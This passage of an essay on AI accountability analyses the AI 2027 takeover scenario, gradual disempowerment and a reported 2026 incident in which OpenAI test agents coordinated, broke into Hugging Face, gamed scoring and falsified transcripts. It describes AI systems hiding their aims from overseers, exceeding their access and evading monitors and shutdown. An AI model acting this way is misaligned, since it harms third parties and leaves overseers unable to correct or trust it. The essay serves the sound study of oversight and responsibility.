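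The difference between the two columns is more relevant to responsibility. The experts thought that affordable measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities or misalignment by nearly half. If so, anyone who could take those measures and doesn't is seriously at fault. But the researchers deliberately left the measures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The estimates therefore can't show which measure would do the most good or who should take it.

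### Whose opinions these are

Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel through direct invitations, referrals by other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About 79% came from Europe or North America. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than successful forecasters do.

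The experts' employers matter more for the responsibility ratings. Among those whose type of employer the study records, 9 worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments, together less than a tenth. More than two thirds worked for universities or other research organisations. The panel was therefore mostly assigning duties to other people. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but a panel of developers might have assigned more responsibility to users and deployers.

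The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, and two of its many authors work there. According to the study, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data, which are public. A bank that uses AI built by other companies would benefit if responsibility fell on developers instead of deployers. There is no sign that this interest affected the results, and the experts' reasons for blaming developers make sense regardless of who funded the study.

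Even an ideal panel could not settle who has a duty to prevent harm. The study describes disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning it concerns values more than facts. More data would not determine whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what a customer's AI system does with them. The experts' opinions are good evidence about what each actor can do and how it contributes to harm. If people who study AI failures think users can do little to prevent them, a policy that relies on careful users will probably fail. But concluding that developers must prevent a harm because they could requires a moral or legal argument, for example that whoever creates a risk should control it. The panel's agreement makes such an argument more plausible.

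The policy conclusions go further beyond the ratings. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, says the experts point to a need for rules and enforcement to back up voluntary action by developers. Several experts did write comments to this effect, but the survey had no question about which measures would work, so this conclusion is mainly the researchers' own argument.

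### Three questions, one score

The study's definition of responsibility has three parts: obligation (how far an actor should take the lead in addressing a risk), capability (how far it has the skills and resources to do so), and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). The experts gave a single score covering all three.

Suppose an expert averages the three parts into one score. A regulator with a clear duty to act (5), few skilled staff (2) and little part in causing the harm (2) gets a 3. A cloud computing company also gets a 3 if it has no recognised duty (1), could shut down a dangerous system (5) and contributes moderately to the harm by hosting it (3). The regulator needs more skilled staff, and the cloud company needs a law that obliges it to act. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the cases differ or what each one needs.

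Experts in the survey gave similar ratings for different reasons, including causes, obligation and capability. One held developers primarily responsible because they make the design decisions. Another gave governments extreme responsibility because protecting the public ultimately falls on them. The comment on misalignment was about capability. Governments can therefore be rated highly responsible even if they are unable to prevent the harm. The panel also had doubts about their ability, and put the chance of catastrophe from regulation failing to keep up with AI at about 14% if nobody takes additional measures.

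The study also explains causal influence in two ways. The definition above covers actors that cause or contribute to a harm, while the introduction describes an actor whose failure to act allows it. A data centre operator that had no part in designing a system but could cut its power might score low on the first and high on the second.

One expert, writing about fraud, rejected the majority's view of governments as a category error, like saying that judges are responsible for crimes. This expert continued to rate governments "minimally responsible" because their job is to make others deal with the risk. The expert is right to distinguish a developer's duty to make its system safe from a government's duty to see that the developer does so, and a rating of 5 for each would not mean that they share one job. But the comparison with judges understates what governments can do in advance. A judge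 hears the case after the crime, whereas a licensing body can refuse permission before anyone builds the system. If the harm would make a trial impossible, only the power to act beforehand is useful.

The single score also covers the whole five years, although an actor's ability to prevent a harm can change in that time. One expert feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents, programs that act on their own, that nobody could turn them off. The expert also suspected that the worst outcomes might be avoidable only within those five years. If so, a developer or government that deserves a 5 today could still have the obligation long after it had become unable to fulfil it.

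## AI 2027 and who could stop a takeover at each step

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a forecast in story form. It follows much the same actors as the survey, month by month, until nobody can stop an AI takeover. The companies are fictional and the dates are guesses, so the story can't show that a takeover is likely. But it is specific enough for readers to ask who could have intervened at each point.

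This detail makes the story less likely to come true as written. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific possibility is valuable even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors drew on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They expect their guesses about the period after 2026 to be less accurate, because AI begins to speed up AI research then.

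### From automated research to a 6–4 vote

OpenBrain, the leading American AI company in the story, uses AI to speed up its research. In January 2027 its new system, Agent-2, triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive outside the company. OpenBrain doesn't release it, and only about 200 employees, 50 American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. China steals a copy in February. By June OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of a successor, Agent-3, and most of its human staff can no longer contribute anything useful.

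In March, OpenBrain makes an important engineering decision to have Agent-3 reason in an internal form that is more efficient than written English, which earlier systems used, but that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the systems kept reasoning mostly in English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

Agent-4 arrives in September and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Tests suggest it is working against OpenBrain. The safety team wants to suspend it and go back to Agent-3, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, alarmed by the memo and by OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Ten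 people vote, but the story doesn't give the split between company and government.

The story has two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending, so only two members would have to change their votes to switch the outcome.

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 and its successor, Agent-5, hide their aims from the people overseeing them. Senior officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. For two years life seems to get better, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In 2030 the AI system that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone.

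In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds systems that are less capable at first but easier to understand. Humanity survives, but a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls the most powerful AI in the world. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's outcomes as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither branch, but they think slowing down was the better choice.

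### Who could act, and for how long

The table follows the race ending of AI 2027 and shows the time left until the end of December 2027. The lists of actors and what they would need to know are inferences from the story.

| Step | Who could still intervene | What they would need to know | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027: Agent-2 speeds up research | Company leaders, the White House, chipmakers and data-centre owners; Congress and the public, if someone informs them | That Agent-2 exists and might survive outside the company | 10–12 months |
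| March–August: AI takes over most of the research | Company leaders, the White House and data-centre owners; China, by treaty or by attacking the chip supply | That nobody can check what goals the systems have | 4–10 months |
| September: signs of misalignment appear | Company leaders, if safety staff persuade them; the White House, if someone informs it | What the tests found and how reliable they are | 3–4 months |
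| October: the committee votes | The committee and the President; staff, Congress and the public, by putting pressure on them | Whether inconclusive evidence is enough to justify stopping | 2–3 months |
| November–December: officials rely on Agent-5 | The President and the committee, if data-centre operators carry out a shutdown; China, by force | That the evidence of safety is false | Up to 2 months |
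| 2028 onwards | Probably nobody | Knowing the truth no longer helps | None |

Some actors lose their chance to stop a takeover very early. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a note that Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. The British government's AI testing institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external releases as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about the systems OpenBrain keeps internal. In July, competing companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President is already on OpenBrain's side.

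The safety staff have the least power, although they know the most. Of the 200 employees who know about Agent-2, only ten are alignment researchers, who work on giving AI systems the intended goals. In May, under new security rules, the company sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they would leak information. Those who remain can advise the leadership or go to the press, but once they lose the vote, they can only hope that they were wrong.

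In AI 2027, knowledge of the danger spreads only after most of the people who learn of it have lost the power to act on it. In January the President could take over OpenBrain, which still depends on its human staff, but few people in government see a reason to. By October anyone can read about the danger in a newspaper, but only ten people can decide what to do, and OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its daily operations and cybersecurity.

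This makes early disclosure to governments and the public seem more valuable than a wiser committee, and real governments may also find out late. Hashim reports in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that, according to the policy commentator Dave Kasten, Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. In the story, a month is a small part of the time available at the start of 2027 but up to half of the time left after the vote.

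In the story, at least, the burden of proof seems to matter more than who sits on the committee. In April, OpenBrain's position is that its methods seem to work and that anyone who disagrees has to show why. Under the Wingspread declaration, the company would instead have had to show that Agent-4 was under control before relying on it. The inconclusive tests of September would then have been enough to stop the company, but OpenBrain treated them as a reason to go on.

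Even well-informed people might not act, because each can leave the job to someone else. *AI 2027*'s cautious officials fear that pausing would hand the future to China. When Ross Douthat asked US Vice President JD Vance in a 2025 interview whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) describes policymakers who think AI companies have their systems under control and people in those companies who think regulation will solve the problem, so if both groups are mistaken, nobody is dealing with the problem.

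The table may even be too optimistic, because Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. There would then have been no memo, leak or vote, and company leaders would have had no clear occasion to stop between March and December.

### Computing power as a point of control

Frontier AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, so people outside the developer could stop a system by cutting off its chips, even if they don't understand how it works. In AI 2027, American companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power and China controls about 10%. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, supplies more than 80% of American AI chips.

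The companies that supply these chips and buildings could intervene at very different speeds. A chipmaker can refuse the next order, but the developer would still have the chips already delivered, so the refusal might take months to have much effect. A data-centre operator could cut the power almost at once, but someone would have to warn it of the danger, and it would probably need a legal right to break its contract with the developer. Without that right, it could face an enormous claim for damages if it acted on a false alarm.

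In AI 2027, the government and OpenBrain agree in August 2027 to have an emergency system for shutting down data centres that show suspicious activity. After the committee votes to continue, nobody orders a shutdown. In December people could probably still shut the AI down, but those with the authority to do it don't want to. A shutdown system therefore needs a rule about when to use it, preferably written before the developer has a competitor two months behind.

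Computing power could also help rivals stop together. The scenario discusses several ways in which the United States and China might check on each other:

- Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off. This is the easiest arrangement to verify, but very costly, because both countries would lose the use of their chips.
- Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report what they are doing, so that permitted work could continue.
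- Spies and satellites could look for secret training runs, but this is the easiest method to evade.

Each country would assume that the other had some hidden data centres. *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so a month's work would take about 20 months. Research this slow would be tolerable during a short pause, but over many years the country that hid more chips would gain an advantage.

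Limits on computing power also weaken as algorithms improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price customers pay to use AI of a given capability falls by a factor of about 50 each year. Training costs may fall more slowly. If they fell by only a factor of ten each year, then in two years a developer could train a system as capable as today's best with 1% of the computing power. A regulator would have to keep lowering the legal limit on the size of training runs, and would eventually have to watch thousands of data centres instead of a few dozen.

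Whoever controls the chips also gains power. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five competing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This leaves the government with only one project to supervise, but it also removes five companies with the expertise and motive to expose OpenBrain's mistakes.

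### How the forecast has fared

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, finds that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would score 85% on a standard test of software engineering by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters may be generous when they grade their own work, though AI Futures Project published its predictions in enough detail for others to check. More importantly, the grades cover only 2025, so they don't test the scenario's claims about misalignment and takeover, which concern later years.

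In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to far exceeding people at every mental task during 2027. The AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it expects this to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If every step took twice as long, as the second estimate suggests, people would have four to six months after the committee's vote instead of two or three. That might be enough time for an emergency order but probably not for a new law.

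When the authors began writing AI 2027, its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not to exist. By publication, 2027 was only the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. They have since moved their forecasts in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in about 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update shortened the project's timelines slightly again.

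When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, Lifland's median date for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, compared with 2029 for Kokotajlo. Lifland also expected the step from there to superintelligence to take about two years instead of one. Some skeptics think AGI is many decades away, which would give governments far longer to write laws and train inspectors. But even if AGI arrives later, the last few steps of a takeover could still take only months.

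For anyone relying on a responsible leader, the scenario's most worrying error is that it overstates the leader's advantage. It puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, whereas the AI Futures Project estimates the real lead at zero to two months. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and by December it is level with DeepCent. A company with a two-week lead could investigate only very briefly before it fell behind. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an alternative scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind. A vote at one company could not settle the matter there, because either rival might build a similar system a few weeks later.

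### Losing control without a decisive moment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control through many ordinary decisions, without a dramatic vote and even if no AI system ever planned to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to do what people want, and threats to strike or withhold taxes would have little effect.

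Each decision could be reasonable for the person who makes it. An employer replaces a department with AI because competitors that have already done so charge lower prices. A ministry lets AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better. The effects can then reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their profits to lobby for rules that favour more automation, and officials who no longer depend on taxes from wages have less reason to resist.

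Intervention points in this process would be hard to list in a table, because nearly everyone could do something at nearly every step, but very few could make a noticeable difference alone. An employer that refused to automate, for example, might go out of business. Nobody would know how much time was left, because no single event would mark the last chance to change course.

The duty to prevent this kind of loss has to fall mainly on those who can set rules for all employers or agencies at once, usually governments. They would also need to measure how much influence people still have, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend. For example, a government could track how much of its revenue comes from taxes on people's work and how often officials overrule AI advice. Neither measure would be decisive, but a steady fall in both would be a warning.

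Governments may become less willing to do this as the problem gets worse. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people realise in 2029 that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, and the story compares this to a poor country with giant oil fields. Such a government can fund itself without its citizens' work. It might still treat them well, but they would have lost one of their main ways to make it do so.

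Gradual disempowerment seems easier to reverse than the takeover in the race ending, at least at first. Voters who dislike the direction of events can elect politicians who will tax automation or reserve certain decisions for people, but voters may not dislike it. In the race ending, people who lose their jobs in 2028 are happy because AI manages the transition so well. A duty to act only after the public complains would then come too late.

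### Should one actor stop the rest?

If many actors could cause a takeover and few can prevent one, perhaps the leading developer or its government should use its advantage to stop everyone else. Some writers on AI risk call this a "pivotal act". The simplest argument for it is that it would lower the total risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a system that takes over. The chance that at least one does is about 41%. If the first developer could safely stop the other four, only its own 10% would remain. Anyone who could reduce a risk of extinction by three quarters would need a very good reason not to.

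The slowdown ending shows how this could happen. The President first closes the competing American projects. He can then do nothing, make a deal with China or race to overpower it. He chooses to race, which the story sums up as "We win, they lose." In 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that AI systems had planned for years. Other countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls, and humanity settles the solar system.

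The main objection is that this would be a takeover by a few people using AI, the outcome they set out to prevent. A note in *AI 2027* compares the Oversight Committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a generation with the power to shape all later generations as it pleases. Some committee members fantasise about ruling the world, but they hold back partly out of conscience and partly because they fear that their allies, or the AI systems, would betray them.

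The committee lets every member read the records of every other member's conversations with the AI, and the full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules. These safeguards protect the members from one another but do much less for the billions of people who aren't on the committee. When an opposition candidate proposes putting the AI under the control of Congress, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. Slowness was also one reason Congress couldn't stop OpenBrain in the first place.

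The arithmetic above leaves out the chance that the winner abuses its position. If nobody would have seized power during the race, a chance of abuse above about 34% would make the pivotal act more dangerous than letting all five developers continue. Nobody can estimate this chance well, and the people most able to act are poor judges of their own trustworthiness. Each of the five developers could also do the same calculation and conclude that it should stop the others, and an attempt to do so might start a war. In AI 2027, China considers going to war when it fears that the United States is about to gain an insurmountable lead.

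Still, the objection applies much more strongly to some decisive actions than to others. A company that shuts down its own dangerous system takes power from nobody. A government that closes an unsafe data centre for six months, under a law that courts can review, is using ordinary public authority, and it can reopen the data centre if it was wrong. Sunstein's reasoning about irreversible harm supports such measures because they preserve future options, and it counts against permanent control by a small group because that would eliminate them.

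Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a verified slowdown, an alternative in which no single actor has to win (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and publish almost everything except the model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained system. Outsiders could then check a developer's work before it was too late to object. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. In *AI 2027*, the two governments reach an agreement only after their AI systems have started negotiating for them.

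## The Hugging Face intrusion and who answered for it

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of trouble but can't persuade the company to stop. A real loss of control in July 2026 did far less damage, but there too, nobody had stopped despite warnings. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to contact one another. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them, without being told to, took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents.

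### What OpenAI knew and when

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August it published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table combines the technical report with a chronology from *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
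|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity in the research network | Traced it to a hacking test; staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal system | Took the system offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
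| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–21 July | A third alert led investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the models, finding one more copy still running on 29 July |

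OpenAI's monitoring partly worked, since it raised alerts 14 days and 6 days before the intrusion, but people mishandled them. The staff on call in June had some excuse, because agents in a hacking test will set off hacking alarms. That excuse was much weaker by 5 July, because the agents had taken over a system that was not their target.

The knowledge was also scattered. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, and the responders in June saw them too. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board the agents had built or why it mattered. This is Thompson's problem of many hands inside one company, because several people each knew something alarming but nobody with the power to stop the tests had connected these facts.

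OpenAI accepted a good deal of blame. It called the incident a "warning shot", acknowledged that its training had reinforced complex cheating, and wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it described the case as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, and it left the question of how it had handled the warnings to a separate review that was still under way.

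Nguyen and colleagues think words like "rogue" and "misaligned" understate the company's responsibility. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some of the work and resumed the tests, and the critics see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. They add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now be slower to speak up.

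The critics are right that a company cannot excuse itself by blaming its software. Still, investigators need to study the agents' behaviour as well as the managers' decisions. If training made the agents more likely to cheat, better management of the July tests would not have fixed that.

### What the others could have done

Outside researchers wrote ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. Some of its tasks were impossible because the software flaw an agent had to exploit couldn't be exploited. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) treat this as an honest mistake, since it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

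OpenAI was better placed to notice the effect on its own agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any of its models before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The company could have found the unsolved tasks in its earlier results. It would not have known which were impossible rather than hard, but it could have removed them or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

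Hugging Face had no way of knowing about the tests, but the agents got in through two flaws in its own systems, which it described in its account of the breach. It disclosed the breach three days after the intrusion ended and had already replaced at least some of the stolen credentials when OpenAI got in touch. A company that stores other people's data has a duty to secure it, but that duty seems much weaker than OpenAI's duty to contain agents it was testing for their ability to hack.

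The outside evaluators arrived after the intrusion. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, beginning on 29 July. OpenAI limited them to a period that excluded the warnings in May, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

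The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission can find out a lot about what its agents did, but is badly placed to decide whether its managers were at fault. METR has since called for broader independent investigations, which The Decoder reports would trace the causes of an incident and check whether the developer's remedies address them.

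Public authorities had little chance of knowing what was happening inside a private test. Several American authorities are now investigating, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and a loss-of-control incident is not necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are accurate, the company's public reports left out about two thirds of the incidents.

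### Hilbert's five layers

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the communication scholar Martin Hilbert (2026), who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media and AI, proposes a way to divide responsibility in such cases. He argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of building and using an AI system, so its actions can always be traced to human intentions. He sorts these choices into five layers: the objective, training, deployment, the user's instructions and continuing care. At each layer, he asks whether a choice belonged to a given party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility that party should bear.

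A developer can be responsible for a particular harm it didn't intend. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the shape of the die but not how any roll will land. It is responsible for the bad results it knew about or should have known about, and more so if it took the risk knowingly than if it was careless.

OpenAI chose what to reward, so responsibility for the objective clearly falls on OpenAI. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying a report in Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or tried to cheat and was caught. Trying to cheat therefore could not lower its mark.

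Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but had read that the test would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI could hardly have predicted this, but it knew that AI systems often cheat on tests, and Hilbert asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. His table also places investors at this layer, though it is hard to see how they contributed to the scoring rule.

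**Training.** OpenAI also carried out the training. Using improved monitoring, it later found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. How much blame OpenAI deserves for this depends on whether it could have seen the trend at the time. The outside investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents. Hilbert recognises that, in general, the evidence of fault lies inside the company. He suggests presuming that a system was defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care.

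The framework's answer is clearest for deployment. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

OpenAI argues in its defence that it has to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do. That is a good reason to test a model without restraints, but doing so makes it more important to contain the test. The need to measure capabilities is a weak reason to go without the reviewer, because a reviewer that only watched and raised an alarm would presumably not have affected the results.

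The **user's instructions** layer hardly applies here, because there was no customer. The test's authors set the tasks, OpenAI's staff ran them, and the agents then began taking instructions from one another. One agent's reasoning included a warning against doing unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Hilbert expects chains of responsibility to grow longer as AI systems direct other AI systems, but he maintains that they still lead back to people. In this case they lead back to OpenAI through its choices at the other layers.

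**Continuing care** means watching a system in use and correcting it when it shows signs of failure. Hilbert assigns this layer to users and operators after deployment, but OpenAI never intended to release the main model. If the layer also covers internal use, the case against OpenAI is strong, because the company had repeated warnings before the intrusion. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse than starting them, because by then OpenAI had evidence of what its agents could do. Whether it was careless or knowingly took a risk depends on what the people who decided to restart had been told.

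Hilbert's framework therefore provides a good answer to the claim that "nobody told the agents to do it". It is less useful for dividing responsibility, because OpenAI occupied nearly all the layers, and dividing the blame among developers, deployers and users makes little difference if they are the same company. It remains unclear how to divide it among the people who designed the training, turned off the safeguards, answered the alerts and approved the restart, and the layers don't separate these people.

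The framework also has no layer for the test's authors, Hugging Face, the evaluators or the authorities, because it starts from the people whose intentions shaped what the system did. This leaves out anyone who is responsible because they could have stopped the system. For example, a regulator with the power to halt a test could have prevented the breach, even though it contributed nothing to the agents' behaviour.

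Hilbert wants a public agency with preventive powers, and points out that existing AI testing institutes can't order a company to do anything. His proposal includes approval before some systems reach the market, but that step could have missed a model that OpenAI was not planning to sell. He also argues that resources should shift from preventive safety to care after deployment and quick compensation, because competition pushes developers to release systems and learn from the results. That shift would be a mistake for irreversible harms, though it may suit harms that people can repair.

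### An Australian portal and other failed tests

Detection and disclosure can take much longer. In Australia, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The access was disclosed only in September, and OpenAI's admission followed on 6 October, more than three months after the access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the first day of the intrusion. Hugging Face's early public notice helped because OpenAI could compare it with its own investigation. Victims can't help in this way if they don't notice an intrusion or don't report it.

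Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google have also gone wrong, in those cases because the developer or a contractor misconfigured them. Responsibility is easier to assign for an ordinary human error like this, which falls at Hilbert's deployment layer. If a contractor made the mistake, the developer may still have had a duty to check the set-up before running its agents in it. But a misconfiguration explains only how agents were able to leave a test, not why they carried on once they were outside, so a developer that only fixes the settings may leave the same behaviour in its next model.

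### If the damage had been permanent

Hugging Face could recover from this breach. The agents downloaded four of its private code repositories, but the company reported that they accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the tests. Both companies could replace stolen credentials and rebuild their systems.

Part of this was luck. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The attack also wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

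People disagree about what the incident implies about larger dangers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). A single breach can't prove him wrong, and these agents were pursuing a test score, not power over people. But the case is evidence of how quickly a leading developer notices and stops agents acting outside its authority.

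If the agents had done something irreversible between 11 and 13 July, the alert of 19 July, Hugging Face's disclosure, the outside investigation and California's lawsuit would all have come too late to prevent it. They could still have helped to prevent a second disaster, if the first had left people able to act.

The earlier alerts could have prevented the harm itself only if someone had been obliged to act on them. A rule could have required OpenAI to suspend all related tests whenever agents reached the internet without permission or took over a system outside their task, and to resume only once someone had explained how it happened. False alarms would make such a rule burdensome, especially in hacking tests. In this case, stopping would have delayed some research, which is a small loss compared with keeping the option to prevent something worse.

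Shutdown also has to be quick. After identifying its agents, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last running copy of the models involved. If the agents had been trying to stay active, nine days might have been far too long, and good records might not have survived. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The changes were small, but a more capable system might hide enough to avoid setting off the alarm and thwart the later investigation.

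Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has become faster at detection. California's complaint says that on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security and before it announced a broader pause, an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

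## Developers' promises to stop, alone and together

In July 2026 only OpenAI could have stopped its tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. Developers will often be the only ones able to stop in time, because they learn what their systems can do before anyone else. It therefore matters a great deal whether a company will stop voluntarily. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to do so in the first published company policy on catastrophic risks from AI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

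### Anthropic's pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's original policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model with each capability would need. The company promised to pause if its models were about to gain a capability before the matching safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

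The pledge always had exceptions. Anthropic could revise the policy, and the 2023 version let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A later version widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to admit the danger and work hard to persuade the US government to act.

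Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares the old rules with those in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

| If Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards and... | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| it has a clear lead | Pause | Delay a "highly capable" model, but only while the lead is significant |
| all its competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay a "highly capable" model until Anthropic matches them |
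| a competitor is about to build a similar model without them | May lower its requirements, if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | No commitment to delay |

The threshold for a "highly capable" model is very high. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or would plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, people have only about six months left to act when OpenBrain's systems reach roughly this level. For models below the threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons but doesn't promise to delay anything.

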